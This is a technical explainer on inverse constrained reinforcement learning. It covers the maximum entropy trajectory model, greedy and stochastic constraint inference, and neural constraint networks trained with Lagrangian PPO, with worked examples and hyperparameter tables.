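# Inverse constrained reinforcement learning with neural constraint networks and Lagrangian policy optimization

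## Learning a constraint when the reward is known

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods that infer unwritten constraints from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In the inverse constrained version, the learner knows the reward and has to work out the constraints from demonstrations by an expert, an agent that does the task well while obeying them. Most of the motivation comes from robotics and automated driving. A designer can usually write down a driving task ("reach the destination quickly") but cannot list everything that a competent driver would refuse to do on the way.

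Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) brought neural networks to the problem in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. (The conference lists Malik first, and later papers usually follow that order.) They introduce the problem with a cartoon of two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches a goal, so an agent trained in the simulator takes the shorter route, over the lower bridge. In the real world a lion occupies that bridge, but the simulator doesn't include the lion. The expert knows about it and takes the longer route over the upper bridge, giving up some of the simulator's reward. The learner never observes the lion, but it sees a capable agent choose a route that earns less reward and can conclude that something rules out the lower bridge.

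This inference depends on knowing the reward, because otherwise the learner could not tell whether the expert took the upper bridge to avoid something forbidden or because it preferred that route. When an expert avoids a tempting shortcut, that is good evidence of a constraint. Staying away from a remote, empty corner is almost no evidence, since no agent would have gone there anyway. A learner that misses this difference will forbid safe behaviour just because the expert did not show it, a problem that later work puts much effort into solving.

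### The formal problem

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for the next state, a reward r(s,a), a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and a time horizon T. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T), whose total reward is

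r(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ).

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π).

A constrained MDP adds a cost function c(s,a) and a budget α ≥ 0. The task is then to maximize J(π) while keeping the expected total cost, J_c(π), at or below α. If α is positive, the constraint is soft, so the policy may incur cost as long as the average total stays within α. Ignoring discounting, if crossing the lower bridge had a cost of 1 and α were 0.1, a policy could cross it in one episode out of ten. If α is zero and costs are never negative, the constraint is hard, and the policy may never take an action that has a cost in the current state. Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints because, they argue, safety rules and physical laws usually have this form.

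A hard constraint can be written as a set C of forbidden state-action pairs. In the inverse problem, the learner receives expert trajectories and the nominal environment, which is the simulator with its reward but without the constraint. It must find a set C such that the best policy avoiding C behaves as the expert did. Because C contains single pairs, it can express "never cross here" but not "cross here only after ringing the bell", unless the state records whether the bell has rung.

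Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) first put the problem in the probabilistic form that later methods use, and it gives a more realistic example. A general-purpose model of cars might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road stays below 100 km/h because of the speed limit and below 4 m/s² because of its engine. State-action pairs beyond either limit never occur in the data, and the method treats the legal and mechanical limits alike.

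Scobee and Sastry also explain where the known reward might come from. It can be a generic objective, such as minimizing time or energy, or the learner can estimate it from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed. For example, they learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from how people walked later. In both cases the method assumes the reward is correct, so if the expert cares about something the reward omits, such as comfort, the method will infer a spurious constraint.

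Even when the reward is known, more than one constraint set can explain the same demonstrations. For example, forbidding everything the expert did not do would explain any set of demonstrations perfectly. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to look for the smallest constraint set that best explains the data.

### Neighbouring problems

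Inverse reinforcement learning is an older, related problem, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The learner has to infer the whole reward, and many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning narrows the search by fixing the reward, which a designer can easily state, and inferring only the constraints.

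One could still represent a prohibition as a negative reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example to show why the choice matters. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain state; the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the second. A learner can explain this by forbidding the state, or by giving it a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces the shortest path's reward to 8.5. Both explanations reproduce the expert's behaviour. But in a new environment where the second path earns only 8, the agent with the penalty goes through the state, since 8.5 is more than 8, while the agent with the constraint still avoids it.

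The demonstrations require only that the penalty exceed 1, so a penalty that was large enough in one environment may be too small in the next. But a constraint works better than a penalty only if the state is equally dangerous in the new environment. If the lion has left, a constraint makes every later agent take the longer route unnecessarily.

Behaviour cloning uses neither a reward nor a constraint. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. One wrong action can lead to a state that the expert never visited, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) recounts the standard bound, in which the loss in total reward can grow with the error rate times the square of the number of steps. At one error per thousand actions over 100 steps, the loss can be on the order of 10 out of a possible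 100, whereas isolated errors would reduce the reward by about 0.1. The same paper proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without additional assumptions. A known reward and a simulator are useful additional assumptions because they let an agent that strays from the demonstrated path still plan its way to the goal.

Control engineers have a parallel method, constrained inverse optimal control, which infers the missing constraint by solving the mathematical conditions that any locally optimal trajectory must satisfy. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) compares the two approaches. The control methods need little data, but they typically require known, smooth equations of motion and a constraint of known form. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can treat the dynamics as a black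 box and represent the constraint with a neural network, but it usually needs a great deal of trial and error, during which the agent may violate the constraint it is trying to learn. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but could rule the method out on physical equipment.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) also start from a known reward and safe demonstrations, but they aim to learn a safe policy directly rather than recover the constraint set. This is enough for a single agent with a single task, but it leaves no separate constraint to inspect or transfer to another robot.

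### The maximum entropy model

To compare candidate constraints, the learner needs a model of how an expert's behaviour depends on reward. An expert who always took the single best path would be easy to model, but real demonstrations are noisy. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model that tolerates noise, and used it to learn the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. In the form that constraint learning uses, the probability of a trajectory is

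P(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) · 1(τ) / Z.

Here 1(τ) equals 1 if the trajectory is allowed and 0 if it contains a forbidden pair. The partition function Z is the sum (or, in continuous spaces, the integral) of exp(β r(τ)) over all allowed trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Allowed trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and their probability grows exponentially with reward. The model is called maximum entropy because, among all distributions that match the demonstrated behaviour on chosen features, it uses the one with the most entropy, which adds no preference that the data do not support.

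The parameter β ≥ 0 measures how strongly the expert favors trajectories with higher reward. At β = 0, the expert picks among allowed trajectories at random, and as β approaches infinity, the expert becomes a perfect optimizer. Scobee and Sastry omit β because multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect.

The bridge example shows how a detour can be evidence of a constraint. Suppose there are only two trajectories, the lower bridge with reward 10 and the upper with reward 9, and let β = 1. With nothing forbidden, Z is e¹⁰ + e⁹, or about 30,100, and the upper bridge has probability 0.27. Ten independent demonstrations that all use the upper bridge would then have a probability of about two in a million. If the lower bridge is forbidden, Z falls to about 8,100 and the probability of those ten demonstrations rises to 1. The strength of this evidence depends on how competent the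 expert is assumed to be, which β represents. With nothing forbidden, a single detour has a probability below 1 percent at β = 5 and 50 percent at β = 0.

A second assumption is that actions have predictable results, so the formula is exact only for deterministic MDPs. If wind could blow an agent onto the better path, the formula would treat that lucky result as the agent's choice. Ziebart and colleagues offer an approximation for random environments, which multiplies in the transition probabilities and assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Anwar and colleagues use the deterministic formula and name this as a limitation of their method. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still builds on the basic model.

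### Training a policy under a cost

Testing a candidate constraint requires finding out how an agent would behave under it. For robots with continuous movements, that means training a policy, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO runs the current policy and estimates the advantage A of each action taken, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then makes actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely, and repeats.

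The danger lies in going too far on one batch of data. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new and old probability and maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, once a good action has become 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further adds nothing to the objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates.

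PPO maximizes a single quantity, whereas a constrained MDP involves two, reward and cost. A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 joins them by acting as a price on cost. The policy maximizes, and λ minimizes,

J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − α).

In practice, the agent trains on the reward r − λc. Between updates, λ rises if the expected cost exceeds the budget and falls if the cost is below it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) treats this as a feedback control problem, with the budget as the setpoint.

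A fixed penalty weight λ chosen by hand seldom suits more than one task, though it is simpler than an adjustable one. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trained simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque under 25 percent. With λ fixed at 0.1, the HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, made no progress, and its torque fell to 13.9 percent and its reward to −0.4. The same value was too weak for a humanoid, whose torque stayed at 28.5 percent. With an adjustable λ, the HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547 with torque at 26.7 percent, slightly over the limit.

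We still need a way to represent the constraint. Scobee and Sastry built the set C by adding forbidden elements one at a time, which works in small discrete worlds. Anwar and colleagues replaced this set with a neural network ζ(s,a), called the constraint network. Its output lies between 0 and 1, near 1 for allowed state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones, so 1 − ζ can serve as the cost.

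The method starts from a randomly initialized network and alternates between two steps. In the policy step, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier trains a policy in the nominal environment to collect reward while keeping the cost 1 − ζ low. In the constraint step, the learner raises ζ on the state-action pairs in the expert's trajectories and lowers it on those in the policy's trajectories. The steps repeat until the policy behaves like the expert, which in the two-bridge world means it no longer uses the lower bridge.

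## 2019–2021: Adding forbidden states one at a time in small discrete worlds

In a small discrete world with known rules, a computer can calculate the partition function Z exactly. Scobee and Sastry's 2019 algorithm can therefore score a candidate constraint without trial and error. The later neural method maximizes the same quantity and also tends to forbid too much.

### The likelihood of the demonstrations

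Suppose the learner has N independent demonstrations τ₁, …, τ_N. Under the maximum entropy model, with β absorbed into the reward, their probability given a constraint set C is

P(D|C) = Z(C)⁻ᴺ · Πᵢ exp(r(τᵢ)) · 1_C(τᵢ).

If the learner has no prior reason to favour one constraint set over another, then by Bayes' rule the set with the highest likelihood is also the most probable.

If C forbids anything that the expert did, even once, one of the indicators 1_C is zero and so is the whole product. The learner can discard every such C. For the rest, the rewards in the product are the same whatever C is, and only Z(C) varies. The best constraint set is therefore the one with the smallest Z, as Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, spell out. They also show that

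Z(C) = Z(∅) · (1 − p),

where p is the probability that an agent unaware of the constraint would violate it. So the learner looks for the constraint that eliminates the most probability without touching a demonstration.

An example world has three trajectories: a fast route with βr = 2, a middle route with βr = 1 and a slow route with βr = 0. The expert always takes the middle route.

| Forbidden | Z | Probability of the middle route | Probability of ten such demonstrations |
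|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.11 | 0.245 | 0.0000008 |
| Slow route | 10.11 | 0.269 | 0.000002 |
| Fast route | 3.72 | 0.731 | 0.04 |
| Fast and slow routes | 2.72 | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the fast route triples the probability of each demonstration, while forbidding only the slow route raises it by a tenth. An agent unaware of the constraint would take the fast route two times out of three, so avoiding it is strong evidence of a constraint, as avoiding the lower bridge was.

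But the learner that forbids both routes has the highest likelihood in the table. Forbidding a trajectory that the expert never took makes Z smaller and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged, so it can never lower the likelihood. In general, a new constraint multiplies the likelihood by (1 − p)⁻ᴺ, which is at least 1 for any number of demonstrations, so forbidding everything the expert did not do always gives the highest likelihood. More data helps only if the expert visits more of the world and so rules out more candidates. Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to avoid this problem.

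Scobee and Sastry add forbidden elements one at a time and stop early. A designer could instead supply a short library of plausible constraints, but that requires knowing roughly what to look for. The objective could also penalize each forbidden element, as Liu and colleagues write it in their survey. Finding the best penalized set, though, means comparing combinations, and a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves and two coloured features has 91 candidate elements and more than 10²⁷ combinations.

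### The greedy algorithm

Each candidate constraint forbids one state, one action everywhere, or one feature, such as "green", which rules out every state-action pair that produces it. The algorithm starts with an empty constraint set and computes how a noisily optimal agent would behave under the current constraints. It then steps that behaviour forward in time and records the share of trajectories that touch each candidate at least once. An older algorithm by Ziebart and colleagues counted the expected number of visits instead, so an agent that stayed in one cell for five steps would count five times.

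The algorithm drops the candidates that conflict with a demonstration and forbids the remaining one with the largest share. It also forbids any action that is certain to lead to a state with no allowed actions, and repeats this check until no dead ends remain. Then it recomputes the behaviour in the smaller world and looks for the next candidate.

Choosing the set of i candidates that eliminates the most probability is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Greedy selection comes with a guarantee, however. After i rounds it has eliminated at least a fraction

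1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best i candidates could eliminate together. This is 100 percent for one candidate and 75 percent for two, and it approaches 63 percent as i grows.

The guarantee covers eliminated probability, and constraints that meet it can still fall far short of the best likelihood. If the best pair of constraints eliminates 99 percent of the probability, each demonstration becomes 100 times as likely. A greedy pair that only just meets the guarantee eliminates 74 percent and makes each demonstration about 4 times as likely. The theorem also does not guarantee that the chosen constraints are the true ones.

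Scobee and Sastry use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to decide when to stop adding constraints. They compare the distribution of demonstrated trajectories with the one the model predicts, and stop when the next constraint would reduce the divergence by no more than a threshold. They don't use a threshold on the likelihood because the likelihood of a data set shrinks as the set grows, even if the model fits equally well.

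Under the maximum entropy model, the reduction is −log(1 − p), so the threshold sets a minimum for p. At Scobee and Sastry's chosen threshold of 0.1, a constraint must eliminate more than 9.5 percent of the remaining probability. In the three-route world, this rule would forbid the fast route and then the slow one, which has 27 percent of the probability that is left. If the slow route had βr = −2, it would have under 5 percent, and the algorithm would not forbid it.

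Because p does not depend on N, the rule gives the same result after one demonstration of the middle route as after a hundred. This is a weakness because, with the fast route forbidden, an expert who was free to take the slow route would still choose the middle one 73 percent of the time. A single demonstration is therefore almost no evidence that the slow route is also forbidden, while a hundred would be convincing. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2026, still adds candidate states by their gain in likelihood and uses a divergence threshold, but with demonstrations from several types of expert.

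### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent moves one cell at a time in any of eight directions, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and loses reward in proportion to the distance travelled. Given 100 demonstrations, the algorithm picked a coloured feature, then an action, then individual cells, and all six picks matched the true constraints. It missed other constraints. For example, it did not identify the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed.

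They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten random draws. The share of selected constraints that were false fell with more demonstrations and rose with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrated behaviour closely even though many of its constraints were false, so a close match is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

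In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) compared their method with the greedy algorithm on the same grid, using ten sets of 100 demonstrations. Their method learns a penalty for each state, action and colour, converts the penalties into probabilities, and treats anything above a cutoff as a hard constraint. With a cutoff of 0.6, it fit the demonstrations as well as the greedy algorithm did, and they judged it equal or better at recovering constraints. It also handles soft constraints and actions that sometimes fail.

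Both teams scored false constraints but not missed ones. Glazier and colleagues defend this by arguing that demonstrations could not reveal blocked cells that no reasonable path goes near. That is a fair way to judge an inference from one task, but missed constraints matter more if a later task sends the agent towards those cells.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking to a goal around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square, used the reward learned from walks without the obstacle, and let the algorithm forbid only cells. It correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It did not forbid every cell of the obstacle, but the cells it forbade made people unlikely to walk through the rest. It also forbade three cells that were free.

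In *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee (2020) found that paths predicted from the inferred constraints, including the three false cells, fitted the walkers better than paths predicted from the true obstacle. The inferred constraints shifted more of the predicted traffic to the left of the obstacle. Scobee suspects that something missing from the model influenced how people walked. A preference for the left side that was missing from the reward could have this effect.

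The algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so a single careless step by a human demonstrator into a forbidden cell removes that cell from the candidates. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) estimates a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single set. Its method can learn from suboptimal demonstrations and partial trajectories, and a robot can use the remaining uncertainty to decide how cautious to be.

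### When actions can misfire

The trajectory formula treats chance outcomes as if the agent had chosen them, which can produce false constraints. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 or 0 with even odds is worth 5 on average. The usual approximation for random environments averages exp(r) over the outcomes, so the lucky outcome dominates and the model values the action at about 9.3. An expert who sensibly declined the gamble would then appear to be obeying a constraint.

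McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, fix this with maximum causal entropy, a version of the model in which each choice depends only on what the agent knows so far. Working backwards from the final step, it computes

Qₜ(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)],

Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp(Qₜ(s,a)),

where the sum runs over allowed actions and E averages over the possible next states. The agent picks action a with probability exp(Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s)). The gamble above now has its proper value of 5, and exp(V) at the starting state takes over the role of Z.

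When transitions are random, a ban on entering a state may be impossible to obey, since any agent could end up there by chance. McPherson and colleagues therefore use chance constraints, which set a limit ψ(x) for each dangerous state x and forbid any action whose probability of leading to x on the next step exceeds ψ(x). A limit of 0 forbids any risk of entering x on the next step, and a limit of 1 imposes no constraint.

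Lowering ψ(x) can only remove actions from the sum, so the likelihood is again highest at the strictest limit the demonstrations allow. The algorithm sets ψ(x) to the largest risk of entering x that the expert ever accepted, or higher if some neighbouring state would otherwise have no allowed action. McPherson and colleagues describe this as learning the expert's risk tolerance. But for states the expert never risked entering, the algorithm assumes the lowest possible tolerance, so it is still biased towards prohibition.

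With this extension, the amount of computation still grows as |S|²(|S| + |A|), as in the deterministic version, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For each candidate constraint, the algorithm needs only the ratio of exp(V) with the constraint to exp(V) without it, and it selects the candidate with the smallest ratio at the starting state. A single backward pass computes these ratios along with V.

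McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm with 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10 percent chance of going in a random other direction. They fixed ψ at 0.25 for every state constraint. The likelihood rose steeply over the first few picks and then levelled off. They report that the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by the fifth pick, but they also say that true constraints remained outside the area the demonstrations covered, and that the sixth pick was instead a false constraint on the edge of that area.

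### Why the method stayed small

Stocking and colleagues tried to extend the table of states to continuous motion. Their example was a pendulum, whose state is an angle and an angular velocity. They divided each range into ten parts, giving 100 cells, and made each cell a candidate constraint. For every cell and every level of torque, they used an equation solver to compute where the pendulum would be a moment later and which candidate cells it would cross. Tracking the crossed cells prevented the model from jumping over a forbidden region.

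The candidate cells had to be the same size because more trajectories pass through a larger cell. It would therefore account for more of the expert's imperfections and could be selected for its size alone. Stocking and colleagues report accurate inference on this pendulum from 65 simulated demonstrations, and also on a more complex pendulum with four state dimensions. The simple pendulum was a favourable test because each true constraint exactly matched one of the candidate cells.

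The table grows quickly with the number of dimensions. At ten divisions per dimension, two dimensions need 100 cells, four need 10,000 and twenty need 10²⁰. Inference time rises roughly with the cube of the number of states, so 10,000 cells require on the order of a trillion operations per round. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* avoids the table by using deep reinforcement learning to learn the distribution of trajectories. It then samples from that distribution to estimate how often an agent would violate a constraint, though someone still has to propose the constraints to check.

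The tabular algorithms also need the transition probabilities, or equations to compute them, which are hard to write down for a walking robot in contact with the ground. Anwar and colleagues name the restriction to discrete worlds and the reliance on known dynamics as the two main limitations of Scobee and Sastry's method. They use a constraint network to avoid listing candidates, and they estimate Z from trajectories sampled in a simulator, so the dynamics don't have to be known.

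## 2020–2021: Fitting a neural network to the likelihood of demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm has to try candidate constraints one at a time because its indicator 1_C(τ) is either 0 or 1, which leaves no gradient to follow towards a better constraint set. Anwar and colleagues replace the indicator with the output of the constraint network, which changes smoothly as the network's weights change. Gradient ascent can then improve the likelihood by adjusting the network's scores for all state-action pairs together.

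### Deriving the constraint step

A trajectory is allowed only if every state-action pair in it is allowed. Its indicator is therefore a product of indicators, one for each step, and the network's version is the product

ζ(τ) = ζ(s₁,a₁) · ζ(s₂,a₂) · … · ζ(s_T,a_T).

Let θ stand for the network's weights. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood from the discrete method, dividing by the number of demonstrations N and putting ζ(τ) in place of the indicator gives

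L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [β r(τᵢ) + log ζ(τᵢ)] − log Z(θ),

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) dτ.

The next step is to differentiate L with respect to the weights, which the symbol ∇ denotes. The rewards β r(τᵢ) do not depend on the weights, so they drop out. The term log ζ(τᵢ) is easy to differentiate because the learner has the demonstrations and can run the network on them. The difficult term is log Z, which involves every possible trajectory. By the chain rule,

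∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ exp(β r(τ)) ∇ζ(τ) dτ.

The derivative of a logarithm gives the identity ∇ζ = ζ ∇log ζ. Substituting it and moving 1/Z inside the integral yields

∇ log Z = ∫ [exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z] ∇log ζ(τ) dτ.

The expression in square brackets is the maximum entropy model's probability for the trajectory τ, with ζ(τ) in the indicator's place. Call this distribution P_θ. The integral is then the average of ∇log ζ(τ) over trajectories drawn from P_θ, and the full gradient is

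∇L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇log ζ(τᵢ) − E[∇log ζ(τ)], with τ drawn from P_θ.

A learner can estimate the second term by averaging over M trajectories sampled from the policy produced in the policy step, as long as that policy roughly follows P_θ.

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each trajectory contributes one term per step. Where the expert and the policy visit a state-action pair equally often, the gradient terms that raise and lower ζ cancel. On a poster about the work, Anwar and colleagues loosely describe this as matching the average cost of the expert and the agent.

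The reward does not appear in the final formula and affects the network only through the trajectories that the policy produces, so a poorly trained policy gives unreliable evidence for constraints. If the policy in the two-bridge world had not yet learned to find the goal and wandered along the river bank, the update would lower ζ on the bank, even though an agent heading for the goal has no reason to go there.

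### The gradient in the three-route world

In the example with fast, middle and slow routes, the expert always takes the middle one. Suppose each route has its own ζ, which can vary independently, and all three start at 0.5. Equal values cancel out of P_θ, so the model predicts the same shares as it would if no route were forbidden. The gradient with respect to a route's log ζ is the route's share of the demonstrations minus its share under the model.

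| Route | Share of demonstrations | Model's share at ζ = 0.5 everywhere | Gradient | Model's share without the fast route | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0.665 | −0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.245 | +0.755 | 0.731 | +0.269 |
| Slow | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.269 | −0.269 |

At first, the gradient lowers ζ on the fast route about seven times as strongly as on the slow one. The network therefore mainly forbids what a reward-seeking agent would do and the expert avoids, as intended. The last two columns show the case where ζ on the fast route has fallen to zero while the other two values are still equal. The slow route now makes up a larger share of the model's behaviour, and the gradient lowering its ζ has tripled. If training continues, the likelihood reaches its maximum with both routes forbidden, as in the discrete method.

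The network tolerates mistakes in the demonstrations better than the greedy algorithm, which permanently removes a candidate constraint after one mistaken step. Suppose that one demonstration in a hundred takes the fast route. The initial gradient on that route is then 0.01 − 0.665 = −0.655, almost as strong as before. If ζ is 1 for the middle route and 0 for the slow route, the gradient reaches zero when the model's probability of taking the fast route is also 0.01. At that point ζ for the fast route is about 0.004, so the network still effectively forbids it.

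The gradients in each column add up to zero because the likelihood depends only on how the routes compare with one another. If all trajectories have the same length, multiplying ζ by the same factor at every state-action pair does not change P_θ or the likelihood. For example, an output of 0.5 everywhere fits the demonstrations as well as an output of 1 everywhere, but the first gives every action a cost of 0.5 and the second a cost of zero. The policy step uses these costs, so something other than the likelihood must set the overall level of ζ.

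Intermediate outputs also turn the hard constraint into a finite penalty. P_θ is proportional to exp(β r(τ) + log ζ(τ)), so an output of 0.5 subtracts 0.69 from βr, and a large enough reward can outweigh that. Liu and colleagues warn that this kind of penalty may be too small in a new environment. The penalty grows without limit, and so approaches a hard constraint, only as ζ approaches zero.

### Products over long trajectories

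For a route with one decision, ζ(τ) is just the network's output. The simulated HalfCheetah runs for 1,000 steps, so ζ(τ) is the product of 1,000 outputs. If the network gives every pair a score of 0.99, the whole trajectory gets 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and looks almost certainly forbidden even though each step looks almost certainly allowed.

The product does little harm to the main gradient, because log ζ(τ) turns it into a sum, but it does affect the model's predictions. Suppose two trajectories have equal reward, but one is scored 1 at every step and the other 0.99. Over 1,000 steps, P_θ makes the second about 23,000 times less likely, the same effect as subtracting about 10 from its βr. A network's ordinary errors can easily reach one percent, and if they all have the same sign along a trajectory, they can outweigh a substantial difference in reward.

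Trajectories of unequal length add another distortion. If the network ζ outputs 0.99 for every state and action, a trajectory of 500 steps is about 150 times as likely as one of 1,000 steps with the same reward. This uniform output doesn't favor any state or action, but under the model it still penalizes longer trajectories. If the expert's demonstrations are short, the likelihood could improve simply because ζ is a little below 1 everywhere.

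Products also cause problems when a learner uses them directly, without taking the logarithm. This affects the importance weights that let the method reuse old trajectories and the term meant to stop the network from forbidding too much.

### The penalty for forbidding too much

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm limits its constraints by stopping early. Anwar and colleagues instead add a regularizer, an extra term in the objective that favours simpler answers:

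R(θ) = δ Σ_τ [ζ(τ) − 1].

The sum runs over the expert's trajectories and those sampled from the policy, and δ is a fixed weight with 0 ≤ δ < 1. The term is zero when the network allows everything and negative otherwise, so maximizing it trains the network to forbid less. Anwar and colleagues include it because a neural network tends to overfit when there are few demonstrations, and because it favours the smallest number of constraints that explain the expert's behaviour.

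In this form, the regularizer can become very weak on long trajectories. The gradient of ζ(τ) is ζ(τ) ∇log ζ(τ), so it shrinks along with the product ζ(τ). For a new network with outputs near 0.5, the product over 1,000 steps is around 10⁻³⁰¹, so the regularizer has no practical effect.

The formula also sums over trajectories, whereas the likelihood averages over them. With M sampled trajectories, the likelihood pushes each one down with weight 1/M, and the regularizer pushes it up with weight δζ(τ). For M = 20 and δ = 0.5, the upward push is stronger whenever ζ(τ) is above 0.1. Over 1,000 steps, that requires a typical per-step output above 0.9977. As written, the regularizer therefore outweighs the likelihood when the network allows nearly everything and has almost no effect otherwise.

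A more practical implementation would average over individual state-action pairs. The penalty would then be δ times the mean of 1 − ζ(s,a) over the expert's pairs, plus δ times the same mean over the policy's pairs. The following calculation assumes that version and also averages the likelihood term per step, which differs from the printed formula.

Under this assumption, the combined gradient multiplies ∇log ζ by

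+(1 + δζ) on the expert's pairs,

−(1 − δζ) on the policy's pairs.

Both δ and ζ are below 1, so the number in the second line is always negative. At δ = 0.5, the downward push has half its original strength when ζ is near 1, three quarters when ζ is 0.5, and nearly all of it when ζ is close to zero. So the penalty slows the network when it begins to forbid a pair that only the policy visits, but it has less effect as ζ falls and can never reverse the direction. In the three-route world, with the fast route gone and ζ on the slow route at 0.5, the push against the slow route weakens from −0.269 to −0.202, but it still moves the network towards forbidding a route that may be safe.

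The policy takes both the bridge with the lion and the harmless slow route, while the expert takes neither, and the regularizer treats the two alike. A penalty strong enough to reverse the direction for every such state-action pair would therefore stop the network from learning any constraint.

The penalty is more useful for pairs that the expert visits, but less often than the policy does. Without the penalty, the net push on ζ for such a pair is downward. With it, and with ζ near 1, the push is upward as long as the expert visits the pair more than (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times as often as the policy. That threshold is a third for δ = 0.5 and a quarter for δ = 0.6, and it rises as ζ falls. If ζ has already fallen to 0.5, the expert must visit the pair more than 60 percent as often as the policy for the push to be upward with δ = 0.5.

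This analysis treats each pair's output as a separate number, but the pairs share the network's weights. An update that raises ζ on the expert's pairs can therefore raise it on nearby pairs, or on all of them. The penalty strengthens this upward push and weakens the downward push from the policy's pairs. This helps settle the overall level of ζ, which the likelihood does not determine. If the output is 0.5 everywhere and δ = 0.5, the expert's pairs push up with a strength of 1.25 and the policy's pairs push down with 0.75, so the common level rises.

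An experiment in an earlier version of the paper supports this. Anwar and colleagues trained networks on the two-bridge world with different values of δ and mapped the output for each of the four moves. The larger δ was, the less the network forbade, and at δ = 1 it forbade nothing. The calculation suggests that this happens because, at δ = 1, the downward push disappears as ζ approaches 1, while the upward push from the expert's data is at its strongest. It also explains why δ has to stay below 1. The maps cover only one small world, and they don't show how to choose δ when the true constraint is unknown. Later researchers proposed other regularizers for the same problem.

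The likelihood and the penalty are computed only from state-action pairs that the expert or the policy visits. For any other pair, the network's output depends on its random initial weights and on what it learned from the visited pairs. A policy for a new task that visits such a pair would therefore be relying on an output that may be wrong.

### Network sizes and settings

The constraint network is small. Its last layer is a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1 without ever quite reaching either end. Its hidden layers use the tanh function, and the optimizer is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Anwar and colleagues report these settings for the environments in which they learn constraints:

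| Setting | LapGridWorld | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 20 | 20 | 40, 40 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Regularizer weight δ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Demonstrations | 1 | 10 | 45 |
| Steps per trajectory | 200 | 1,000 | 500 |

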